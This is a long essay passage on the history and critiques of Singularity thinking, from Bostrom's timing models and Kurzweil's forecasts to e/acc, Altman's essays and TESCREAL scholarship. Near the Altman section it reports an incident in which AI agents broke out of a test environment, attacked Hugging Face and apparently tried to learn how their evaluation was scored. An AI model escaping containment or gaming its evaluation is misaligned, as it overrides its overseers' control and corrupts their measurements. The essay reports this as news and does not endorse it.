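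The calculation assumes that success would end death for everybody and that failure would kill everybody at once. It also assumes that no other catastrophe happens during the year, and it gives no weight to future generations. The assumption about ending death matters most. If success gave each person only twenty more years, someone who died of old age during the delay would lose those twenty years, while a victim of the catastrophe would lose them plus an average of forty ordinary years. Three deaths from waiting would then count about as much as one from the catastrophe, and cutting the risk of catastrophe by roughly a quarter of a percentage point would justify a year's delay.

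The threshold is about seven million times higher than the utilitarian's one in a billion, but still low. If a superintelligence built today had a 20% chance of killing everyone and a year's work would remove a tenth of that risk, waiting would lower the risk by two percentage points, almost three times the threshold. If the risk were only 2%, the same proportional progress would lower it by 0.2 points, and waiting would cause more deaths than it prevented.

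### The case for speed in 2026

Bostrom (2026) devoted a paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, to this neglected half of his old argument. Responding in part to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, he argued that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He compared the decision to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

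Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the chance of failure is below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97%.

That figure is arithmetically correct but a poor guide to what people want. At a 97% risk, almost everyone dies immediately, and the average rises only because of the slight chance of an immense lifespan. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and he adjusts for this in later models. The calculation also gives a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year. At the 3% discount rate he uses in many of those models, the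 limit falls to about 44%, or 72% if life after success would be twice as good.

His models of timing are more useful because they allow people to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let p be the risk of launching now, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate afterwards. Without discounting, the best time to wait is

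t = (1/r) ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if this is negative. Very fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress makes it pointless, so the longest waits come in between.

Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, because a constant risk of that size gives an average of forty more years. But people's risk of death is not constant. It is low for most of those now alive and rises as they age, so only about 0.7% of them will die in the coming year. Putting both rates into his formula, with safety work removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year, gives very different advice:

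| Risk if launched now | Best wait with 2.5% dying each year | Best wait with 0.7% dying each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 12 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 21 years |

The last column overstates the longer waits because today's population will die faster as it ages. Even so, Bostrom's assumption makes the first years of waiting look more than three times as harmful as they are, and much of his case for short delays depends on it.

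He also argues that the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Before anyone has a system capable of superintelligence, safety researchers must work on weaker substitutes. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use its abilities in their research, so he expects some months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, before the easier problems run out. In his models, the best strategy is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that stage quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

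Bostrom's emphasis has changed more than his premises. He already wrote in 2003 that concern for existing people favours speed, and the summary *Superintelligence 27* attributes the same point to his 2014 book. But in 2003 he presented safety as the main lesson and the interests of existing people as a qualification, while in 2026 he analysed only those interests. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explained that he had also planned to cover reducing existential risk, but had left it for work that "might never get done". His reason for haste has also changed, from a coming war fought with nanotechnology to the ordinary deaths that happen every day.

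Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thought the paper amounted to a case for accelerating AI, and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*). A critic in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* predicted that people would quote the surgery metaphor and the slogan as vague support for acceleration and ignore the qualifications. Bostrom appears to have replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or endorse it all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. If so, the 2026 paper cannot settle when to build superintelligence, even by Bostrom's own standards. Under the utilitarian calculation of 2003, giving even a small weight to future generations would greatly lengthen the delay worth accepting.

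### Whether waiting makes anyone safer

All these calculations assume that delay reduces the risk. Time alone does not reduce it, and a delay that stops only careful developers could increase it. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists many ways a pause might backfire. Work might move to military projects or less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive when it ended. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to stop later, and strong enforcement might lead towards totalitarian government or a permanent ban.

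Waiting also leaves the world exposed to other catastrophes, which matters even to someone who cares only about the long-term future. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background risk against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. In Bostrom's summary of the model, people should wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly background risk. If that risk is one in a thousand, another year must improve the chance of a successful launch by at least a thousandth of its present value. This is much stricter than the threshold of one in a billion in *Astronomical Waste*, which leaves out any risk that builds up during the delay. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

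Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. He considers it unclear who leads now and estimates that any lead is a few months. A company acting alone could therefore manage only the shortest of the pauses his models recommend. A longer pause would need cooperation between rivals or government action, and would carry more of the dangers he lists.

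## Kurzweil and after: the Singularity as a favourable trend

Bostrom treated the date of superintelligence as something people could choose, and asked which date was best. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for his work on text and speech recognition, thinks a trend older than humanity sets the date. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that human life "will be irreversibly transformed". Like Vinge, he expects minds far greater than ours, but he also expects people to merge with them, so that nobody has to deal with them as separate beings.

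### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases the forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each stage of an evolutionary process supplies tools that speed up the next, as today's computers help engineers design tomorrow's, so progress is exponential. He estimates that the rate at which people replace one basic technical approach with another doubles every decade. On that estimate, the twentieth century's progress would take about 14 years at the 2000 rate, and the twenty-first's would take nearly 15,000, roughly a thousand times as long. Kurzweil gives rounder figures of 20 and 20,000. He thinks most experts go wrong by assuming that the next fifty years will bring roughly as much change as the last fifty.

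An appendix to the book contains a small model of computing. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If computing power is proportional to W, and new knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, then

dW/dt = cW,

where c is a constant, and W grows exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, at a rate b, then c becomes c·e^(bt) and W grows in proportion to exp[(c/b)·e^(bt)]. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, because the rate of growth itself keeps rising.

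Neither version reaches infinity on any date. Kurzweil notes that knowledge would become infinite on a particular date if it grew by a rule such as dW/dt = W², which produces the same kind of hyperbola that von Foerster fitted to population. He rejects that rule because finite matter and energy could hardly hold infinite knowledge. His Singularity is therefore not a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil (2006) confirmed this in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, after a challenge from the writer Kevin Kelly. He agreed that the Singularity is "not a discrete event" and explained that he had in mind the event horizon of a black hole. He thinks seeing past that horizon is difficult but not impossible, and he expects people to understand more as they become more intelligent. Moravec had told Vinge much the same in 1982.

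### How he arrives at 2045

Kurzweil bases the date on a calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs. He estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so ten billion brains perform 10²⁶. In the early 2030s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second and the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines would match all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, and a year's new machines would be a billion times as powerful as all those brains together.

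Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045 rather than the early 2030s because he does not think machines will have expanded human intelligence profoundly enough by the earlier date. AI Impacts objects that he gives no clear reason why the disruption would not come until machines are a billion times ahead of human intelligence. That threshold makes sense as an upper limit, a point by which something drastic should already have happened, but this is different from predicting that the Singularity will happen in 2045.

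His later figures make the date harder to defend. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity is Nearer*, reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when the earlier book came out. This strongly supports the prediction of continued exponential growth. But in 2005 he said that computing per dollar was doubling about every year, and eighteen such doublings would have multiplied it by 262,000. The actual increase corresponds to one doubling every sixteen months, the figure he now gives, so growth slowed when the double exponential required it to speed up.

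Getting from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ requires thirty doublings, which would take forty years at sixteen months each. Kurzweil's original threshold would then move to the early 2070s unless spending grew far more than he assumed. Yet he keeps the 2045 date and writes that "we have kept on schedule", though he now expects a smaller increase in intelligence by then. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on his forecasts, quotes his claim that people will multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045, while in the 2024 book he writes of extending minds "many millions-fold".

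Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, attacked the forecast on different grounds in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), he argued that machines as capable as people need suitable software as well as hardware. In his view, programmers could get that software by developing a detailed science of the brain, duplicating brains, or building an equivalent from scratch. He thought the necessary science was unlikely by 2045. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book, which has a long chapter on reverse-engineering the brain.

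Kurzweil's timing has held up better than his reasons. He expected working software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a machine that could pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. AI has advanced at about that pace, but mainly because engineers trained large networks on data, which is closest to the route of building AI from scratch. This didn't require a complete science of the brain, so Allen's strongest reason for doubt turned out not to matter much.

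### Milestones and curves that level off

Kurzweil drew a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" to show that the acceleration is much older than computers. For each milestone in the history of life and technology, he plotted how long ago it happened against the time until the next one. The gaps shrink from two billion years between the origin of life and cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step multiplying the number by ten, and the points lie close to a straight line.

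Kevin Drum, a blogger at the Washington Monthly, extended the line in September 2005 and found that the Singularity should already be "right on our doorstep". Kurzweil answered by email that nobody can validly extend a line on such a chart. He is right, but his answer weakens the chart as evidence for his law. A straight line at that slope means each gap is a fixed fraction of the time left before the present day. This is von Foerster's hyperbola, with the fatal date at the moment of drawing, rather than an exponential that leads to 2045. Kurzweil told Kelly that the charts were meant only to show that acceleration had occurred.

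Kelly doubted that they showed even this. On his website, The Technium, he argued that any chart on such scales will put the explosion at "now". Suppose, for example, that historians in every age list one great event from the past ten years, one from the past hundred and one from the past thousand, because they know more about recent events and care more about them. A monk who did this in 1200 would find that history had been accelerating towards 1200.

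In anticipation of criticism, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of milestones from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and found the same trend. The physicist Theodore Modis had also merged 203 events from thirteen lists into 28 clusters, with a similar result. Combining lists removes the quirks of individual compilers, but not a preference for recent events that they all share, and these compilers all worked in the late twentieth century. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since cities and computers followed each other faster than cells and animals did, but the lists cannot show how much.

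Modis himself drew the opposite conclusion from his milestones. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he argues that every natural process that looks exponential turns out to follow an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a ceiling. The percentage by which a standard S-curve falls below the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the gap is 1%, which is invisible in rough data. At 10%, the gap is 10%, and only a tenfold increase remains. So people early in an S-curve can easily believe that it has no ceiling.

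Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new one takes over when the old one flattens. Computing was already growing exponentially before the transistor, and he expects that growth to continue when transistors reach their limits. He also told Kelly that one may extend an exponential only after checking that the technologies to support it are available and will not saturate. This is a good reply, but it means that the case for future growth depends on the candidates for the next technology, because the curve shows only that past searches for one succeeded.

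In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis later checked his own forecasts. His exponential curve had predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he found none. His S-curve put the next one around 2033, possibly as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The AI systems of the mid-2020s are a strong candidate for a milestone, but they arrived later than the exponential curve predicted and well before 2033.

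The choice of measure can even reverse the apparent trend. According to an article quoted on Deric Bownds's blog in 2010, a researcher called Huebner divided the number of innovations by world population and concluded that innovation had peaked in 1873. World population had grown almost fivefold since then, so innovations per person could fall while the total kept rising. Huebner's measure is reasonable for judging how inventive people are, and Kurzweil's for judging how fast the world is changing.

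### Understanding in place of work

Kurzweil called a chapter of the 2005 book "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", but he had changed the meaning of the word. He defines a Singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and "has reflected on its implications" for his or her own life. In an endnote he quotes Yudkowsky's definition, which requires a person to work for the Singularity, and then gives his own. He adds that people can advance the Singularity by promoting democracy, opposing totalitarian ideologies, or creating music and art. Many people already do these things for other reasons, so they would have to do almost nothing extra to advance it in this way.

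Kurzweil's most specific advice is to stay alive by using present medicine as a bridge to biotechnology, and biotechnology as a bridge to nanotechnology, which he believes will let people live as long as they want. He was therefore "aggressively reprogramming" his own biochemistry with supplements and medicines. Tim Freeman had given Yudkowsky similar advice in 1996.

Max More worried that people who expected the Singularity would neglect present problems. Kurzweil shared his dislike of "passive Singularitarianism" and warned that even small delays to new technologies condemn millions of people to suffering and death. But on the same page he wrote that two world wars had failed to make "the slightest dent" in the pace of technology. Both statements can be true, since a regulator may hold up a particular drug for years without affecting the overall trend. In that case, activists can save lives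 by speeding up the drug, but they cannot carry out the task Yudkowsky had set, which was to bring the Singularity closer.

Kurzweil did advocate specific policies. He testified to the American Congress in favour of spending tens of billions of dollars a year on defences against new biological threats, and he wanted faster approval of medical technology and safety guidelines for nanotechnology. He had much less to propose on AI. He knew of Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI, but thought that no purely technical strategy could contain a greater intelligence. His advice, which he admitted was vague, was that people should practise liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge, in the hope that the machines would pick up these values.

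Kurzweil worried less than Yudkowsky because he expected people to merge with AI. AI will be so deeply embedded in people's bodies and brains, he wrote, that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". But on his timetable, machines match human beings in 2029, and people connect their brains to the cloud only during the 2030s. For some years, then, there may be machines that are more intelligent than any person and not connected to anyone's brain, and the merger cannot explain why those machines would be safe. The book touches on this worry in a dialogue, where a character called Molly says "That's just what I was afraid of" when she hears that the machines will preserve biological humans as people preserve the rainforest.

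### A forecast that works as advice

Kurzweil is more cautious about whether the Singularity will be good than his reputation suggests. He treats its arrival as practically certain and a good outcome as likely if people prepare. He calls the Singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian" and says it will also increase people's power to destroy. In 2024 he wrote that "if we fail, our very survival is in question". In an interview for BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he described the Singularity as the point "where we no longer have control of AI", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the AI will be us.

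Many readers remember only that the Singularity is coming and will be wonderful. Strictly speaking, such a forecast gives nobody a reason to act, but in practice people can take it as advice. Suppose a newspaper editor tells a town that a railway will certainly come and make everyone richer. He has given no instructions, but his readers buy land near the station, and they see a woman who wants an inquiry into the safety of the bridge as holding up the inevitable. People who hear that something is certain and good conclude that they should join in and not obstruct it. They are also less likely to examine this advice because nobody has stated it.

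Kurzweil has always meant his forecasts for practical use. He began studying trends because he had seen inventions fail when their timing was wrong, and he compares inventing to surfing, where one has to catch the wave at the right moment. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) opens with the joke that readers would get $40 trillion just by understanding the essay. The serious point is that share prices would rise if investors came to expect faster growth, so belief in the trend can attract the money that keeps it going.

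The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in *The Singularity Is Far* that superintelligence and uploading might well come within a century, but that they were less likely than enthusiasts supposed and did not remove the need to deal with war, poverty and disease. Kurzweil would agree about that need, but he thinks "only technology" can meet such challenges on the necessary scale, so in his view speeding up technology is already a way of dealing with them.

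### The Summits and the university

Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute appeared at the same events for several years. The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University in May 2006, with Kurzweil as the main speaker. Yudkowsky and Bostrom also spoke, as did sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Later Summits alternated between California and New York. They brought the Institute publicity and donors, but much of the audience came for Kurzweil's version of the idea. Before the New York Summit of October 2011, Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* described the debate as being about when the Singularity would happen and no longer about what would happen afterwards, which was the Institute's central concern.

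In 2008 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the X Prize competitions, set up Singularity University on a NASA research campus in California, with support from Google. It sold short courses to executives and ran a summer programme in which students planned ventures that might help a billion people within ten years, but it was not an accredited university. The programme covered AI alongside biotechnology, robotics and energy, and students did not have to take a position on whether anyone would ever build a mind greater than ours. Some people who preferred the older meaning complained that the university had reduced the Singularity to dramatic technological change, which could be said to have happened already.

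The Singularity Institute transferred the Singularity Summits to Singularity University and changed its own name. The university, which taught people how to use the trend, kept the word "Singularity", while the people who feared the event continued their work without using the term.

### Acceleration as a duty

In 2022, a group of mostly pseudonymous writers again treated the trend as a cause to promote. They called their view effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a play on effective altruism, the movement in which much of the concern about AI risk had developed. The best known was the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), he and a co-author argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy. They argued that intelligent civilisations do this very well, so people should follow the "will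 of the universe" and help them grow. They had no particular loyalty to biological life and accepted that future minds might not be human.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, gave the movement a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He wanted abundance for human beings and named Kurzweil among his intellectual heroes. He also called for deliberate acceleration "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns".

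That phrase reverses Kurzweil's argument. If two world wars could not slow the trend, nobody needs to ensure it. A trend that people have to ensure is a policy, which they can also reject. The e/acc writers have the same difficulty, because they say acceleration is unstoppable and then urge people to fight those who want to stop it. Their argument from physics also has a gap, because even if the universe favours systems that use more energy, that is no reason to want more of them.

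Andreessen's better argument is that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called a form of murder. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had also counted the deaths caused by delay, but Bostrom weighed them against the risk of killing everyone, while Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign to demoralise society. He treated that risk as zero, and this assumption alone implies that no delay can ever be worthwhile.

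### The gentle Singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published his own version, *The Gentle Singularity*, in June 2025. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and Altman (2025) adds that it is so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which is a new use of the term. In Vinge's sense, nobody could say much about what lies past the horizon, but Altman predicted systems that reach new insights in 2026, which has come true, and robots that do useful work in the physical world in 2027.

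*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes Altman's forecast as a set of concurrent feedback loops. AI improves research, research produces better AI and better robots, and the robots build the infrastructure for more powerful AI. Each step soon seems routine to people living through it. Altman wrote, "The singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims "ChatGPT is already more powerful* reports that he was proud of having written this line without AI.

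Altman argues that researchers should first solve the alignment problem, which he describes as making sure that AI systems act towards what people really want over the long term. Companies should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controls too much of it. He also asks the public to start discussing the broad limits within which people may use it. The order is sensible, but he does not say what OpenAI would do if it became possible to make superintelligence cheap and widely available before anyone had solved alignment.

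| Text | Forecast | Value | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Exponential progress leads to a merger with machines by about 2045 | Very good if people manage the dangers | Stay alive, invest in defences, avoid needless delay |
| The e/acc writers, 2022 | Physics favours ever more intelligence | Growth is good even if human beings do not remain in charge | Accelerate and oppose restrictions |
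| Andreessen, 2023 | Technology and markets can keep producing abundance | Good for human beings | Build, and treat slowing down as harmful |
| Altman, 2025 | The takeoff has begun and will feel gradual | Very good, though many jobs will go | Solve alignment, then spread access |

Critics disagreed about how to read Altman's essay. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summed up its message as "AI is all upside", which is a little unfair, since Altman predicts that whole classes of jobs will disappear. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the essay's openness but thought Altman was trying to persuade people that everything would be fine when by default it would not be. This complaint is more serious, because people adjust to each small loss of control as easily as to each new convenience, so a change that feels gentle from day to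 day can still end badly.

Altman went further in July 2026, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and Elon Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects the remarks with an incident earlier that month, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident did not prove the Singularity had arrived, because the models were still pursuing a task that people had assigned and OpenAI could still shut them down. He thought a Singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself.

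Jackson's test concerns independence, while Vinge's concerns intelligence. A machine could surpass every human in intelligence and still do only what people ask. Some of Jackson's facts needed revision. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. That goal grew out of the assigned task, but nobody had told them to pursue it this way.

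Neither Altman nor Musk made a request in his announcement. Altman said the result would be "hugely positive" and that he had begun to think about "what is the next thing". Jackson asked companies to keep control of what they deploy. Two months later, Altman's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked companies to slow down.

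## Religion, ideology or forecast: how scholars and critics read the movement

People were comparing the Singularity with the Second Coming long before Altman and Musk announced in 2026 that the Singularity had arrived. "The Rapture of the Nerds" was a familiar joke by 2012, when Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used it as the title of a novel. Members of the movement made the comparison too. Brin and Sandberg had raised it in the 1998 debate, and Kurzweil's 2005 book includes a picture of him as a street prophet with a sign about the end. Scholars have since tried to define the resemblance, though some think politics or eugenics explains the movement better than religion does.

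### The comparison with religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the fullest comparison in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He read popular books on robots and AI, chiefly by Moravec and Kurzweil, alongside ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found that writers in both groups feel out of place in the present world and expect a perfect one to replace it, where they will live in new and better bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the new body is a computer that runs an uploaded mind.

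James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, thinks most Singularitarians assume that they and other well-connected technical people will merge with superintelligence, while slower people miss out, as unbelievers do in Christian novels about the end times. He called the Singularity Institute messianic because its staff hoped to build one benevolent machine that would protect everyone from the bad ones. Some believers welcome the parallel. In 2006 the Mormon Transhumanist Association listed the features that the Singularity shares with the Mormon Millennium: a great change that few people see coming, transformed bodies, indefinitely long lives, and human work that helps bring all this about.

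These examples show that the stories are alike. Critics often go on to claim that the believers have religious motives, that the idea descends from religion, or that the forecast is false, and each claim needs its own evidence. In 1914 H. G. Wells published a novel in which "atomic bombs" destroy the world's cities and the survivors set up a peaceful world state. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and the next year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs were later built, even though the forecast of them came with an apocalyptic story and reached one of its main believers through science fiction. The world state in the novel never came about.

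Singularitarians usually answer the comparison with religion by saying that the Singularity would have natural causes, that people would bring it about, and that it might go badly. Yudkowsky had kept mystical readings out of the Principles for the first reason. The appeal to human effort is weaker than it looks, because many nineteenth-century American Protestants believed that Christians had to build the Kingdom of God on earth before Christ would return. They had turned a prophecy into a programme of work, much as Yudkowsky did with Vinge's forecast. Uncertainty about the outcome is a better answer, because the faithful in the Book of Revelation are sure of a happy ending, while Singularitarians can do everything right and still die with everyone else. But this answer fits Yudkowsky's views in 2001 better than his views in 1996, when he was more certain that the Powers would be ethical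 than that the sun would rise.

Hughes writes in an essay that a scientific view of the world supports only uncertainty, not historical inevitability. He thinks transhumanists are torn between their faith in progress and their knowledge that humanity may have no future.

Hughes traces the movement to Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet, who expected reason to conquer disease and death, and he notes an old argument that Enlightenment hopes of progress were Christian hopes in secular form. This claim of religious descent is plausible, but if it makes the Singularity a religious idea, it does the same for socialism and much of liberalism. Hughes sees millenarian possibilities in his own egalitarian version of transhumanism, and he does not use the argument as a refutation.

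### What believers' motives can prove

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, writes in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that some twentieth-century atheists felt their lives lacked meaning, purpose and hope, and so invented a secular religion with a heaven that people would build themselves. The writer Ozy Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about this.

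In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, more than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from human accomplishment and not from God, and about two-thirds were atheists, agnostics or otherwise secular. These results don't settle whether the movement is religious, because an atheist can still want a heaven. Most respondents were also not Singularitarians, since only a minority expected a Singularity by the middle of the century.

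The early texts support Torres's claim better than anything in the Truthdig essay does. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life". Vinge admitted in 1998 that he had probably taken up the subject hoping to satisfy an inner need. For at least these two men, the Singularity served some of the purposes that religion serves for other people.

Yudkowsky thinks people's motives for believing in the Singularity have no bearing on whether the forecast is true. When Horgan mentioned having called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, Yudkowsky answered, "you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people. This never works." He argued that whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on facts about algorithms, and that some people would be escapist either way. He compared the question to whether there are goblins in the closet, which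 is best settled by opening the door and looking, however foolish the people who believe in goblins may be. Nobody could observe the answer directly, but he thought some facts gave indirect evidence. For example, if human ability were a natural ceiling, chess programs should have become much harder to improve once they passed the best human players, and they did not.

He is right that motives cannot make a forecast false, but "never" is too strong. Most people cannot judge the algorithms, so they have to decide whom to believe, and motives matter to that decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener gives a forecast a 20% chance of being true. Careful forecasters would endorse it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so their endorsement raises the listener's estimate to 50%. People who badly want it to be true might endorse it 90% of the time if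 true and 80% if false, so their endorsement raises the estimate only to 22%.

Discovering that the believers are engaged in wishful thinking therefore makes their testimony nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't push the estimate below the original 20%. A critic who wants to go lower needs an argument about machines. The same discount applies to sceptics who find it comforting to think that life will go on as usual, a feeling Yudkowsky calls "a sense of eternal normality". It applies only to testimony, however. A reader in 1996 had only Yudkowsky's word that the Powers would be good, and had every reason to discount it. But the steady fall in the price of computing was publicly documented, and Yudkowsky's hopes had no effect on it.

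### The movement as political thought

Other scholars take the movement's politics more seriously than its resemblance to religion. Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, whose title borrows from Yudkowsky's essay, studied mainly American sources from the 1960s onward on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence. She identified three ideas of the posthuman future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. They differ over who or what makes history. One gives that role to the free individual, who uses technology to remake himself without limit. Another gives it to the market, which brings together knowledge that no planner could collect. A third relies on adding up individual interests rationally over the long term. Taillandier considers all three liberal, and reads them as part of an effort after the Second World War to give liberalism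 a future.

Liberal ideas are easy to find in the movement's own texts. A person who signs up for cryonics is trying to remake his own life, the Extropians made Spontaneous Order one of their principles, and Bostrom's 2003 calculation adds up the well-being of everyone who might ever live. Yudkowsky's argument of December 1998 is much harder to place in the liberal tradition. He did not propose to add up people's interests, and he would have let a superintelligence override them all if the true morality required it. His 2004 proposal, to have a machine act where people's considered wishes agree, is far closer to that tradition.

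Bell and Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), trace transhumanism back to British socialists after the First World War. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal wanted to abolish capitalism and redesign the human body. Bernal expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to lead the way into space, and thought the people who stayed behind might live in a human zoo so well run that they never noticed. Transhumanism became mainly liberal only during and after the Cold War. So the Extropians' libertarianism was one political version of a much older hope of redesigning human beings.

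Socialists and liberals shared what Bell and Taillandier call vanguardism, the belief that a scientific or economic elite should identify humanity's future and lead everyone else towards it. They also tended to think that changing human nature would achieve more than designing better institutions, and that politics would eventually disappear. The main examples from the 1990s onward are More and Bostrom, but the description also fits Yudkowsky's programme of 2000, in which a small private team would build a mind for everyone. Yudkowsky rejected leaders within the movement, but his programme gave people outside it no vote on the machine.

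Hughes attributes the libertarian strain to the belief that the Singularity is inevitable. On this view, nobody needs a government to produce something that will come by itself, and only a few programmers can prevent a disaster if governments are too slow. This description was fair when he published it in 2012, but the Institute now wants governments to stop the work, so the same forecast can evidently support opposite politics.

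Hughes was also a party to the quarrel, as a member of the World Transhumanist Association's left wing. By his account, libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned to take over the association's board in 2009 and pushed the left out. His surveys found that left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one.

### The TESCREAL bundle

The most disputed reading comes from Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who published a joint paper in 2024. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that humanity's descendants will spread through the universe and remake it. The rationalists grew up around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, effective altruists try to do good by careful calculation, and longtermists give great moral weight to the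 far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, traces the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and argues that many of the eugenicists' prejudices survive among the people building it.

The evidence that the movements share people is strong. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were active Extropians before Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and did much of the arithmetic behind longtermism. Ben Goertzel, another former Extropian, popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" and wrote a cosmist manifesto. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* also names Moravec, Drexler and several pioneers of cryptocurrency as members of the early mailing list, though its figure of about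 a hundred members is far below the thousands that Hughes gives for the list and its offshoots. Money also connects the groups. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, co-founded two organisations that study existential risk.

Some values have also lasted. Asked how many people may die to prevent a dangerous AI, Yudkowsky replied that enough must survive to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Truthdig quotes this reply as an example of where such thinking leads. The reply closely matches the Plan of 2000, which put the survival of the species ahead of individuals.

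The argument connecting transhumanism with eugenics has several parts, some stronger than others. Globaia, which has published a digest of the paper, reports that Julian Huxley developed transhumanism while he was president of the British Eugenics Society, from 1959 to 1962. The usually quoted passage dates from 1957, before his presidency, but the error matters little because Huxley was already arguing for eugenics in 1936. Bell and Taillandier confirm that Huxley and Haldane supported eugenics, and add that both men attacked Nazi race science.

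The hope of improving human beings goes back partly to Huxley, but he had little to do with the idea of the Singularity. Good's argument does not involve human heredity, and improving human brains is only one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. Eugenics is therefore a reasonably clear ancestor of transhumanism but only faintly connected to the forecast that Singularitarians adopted.

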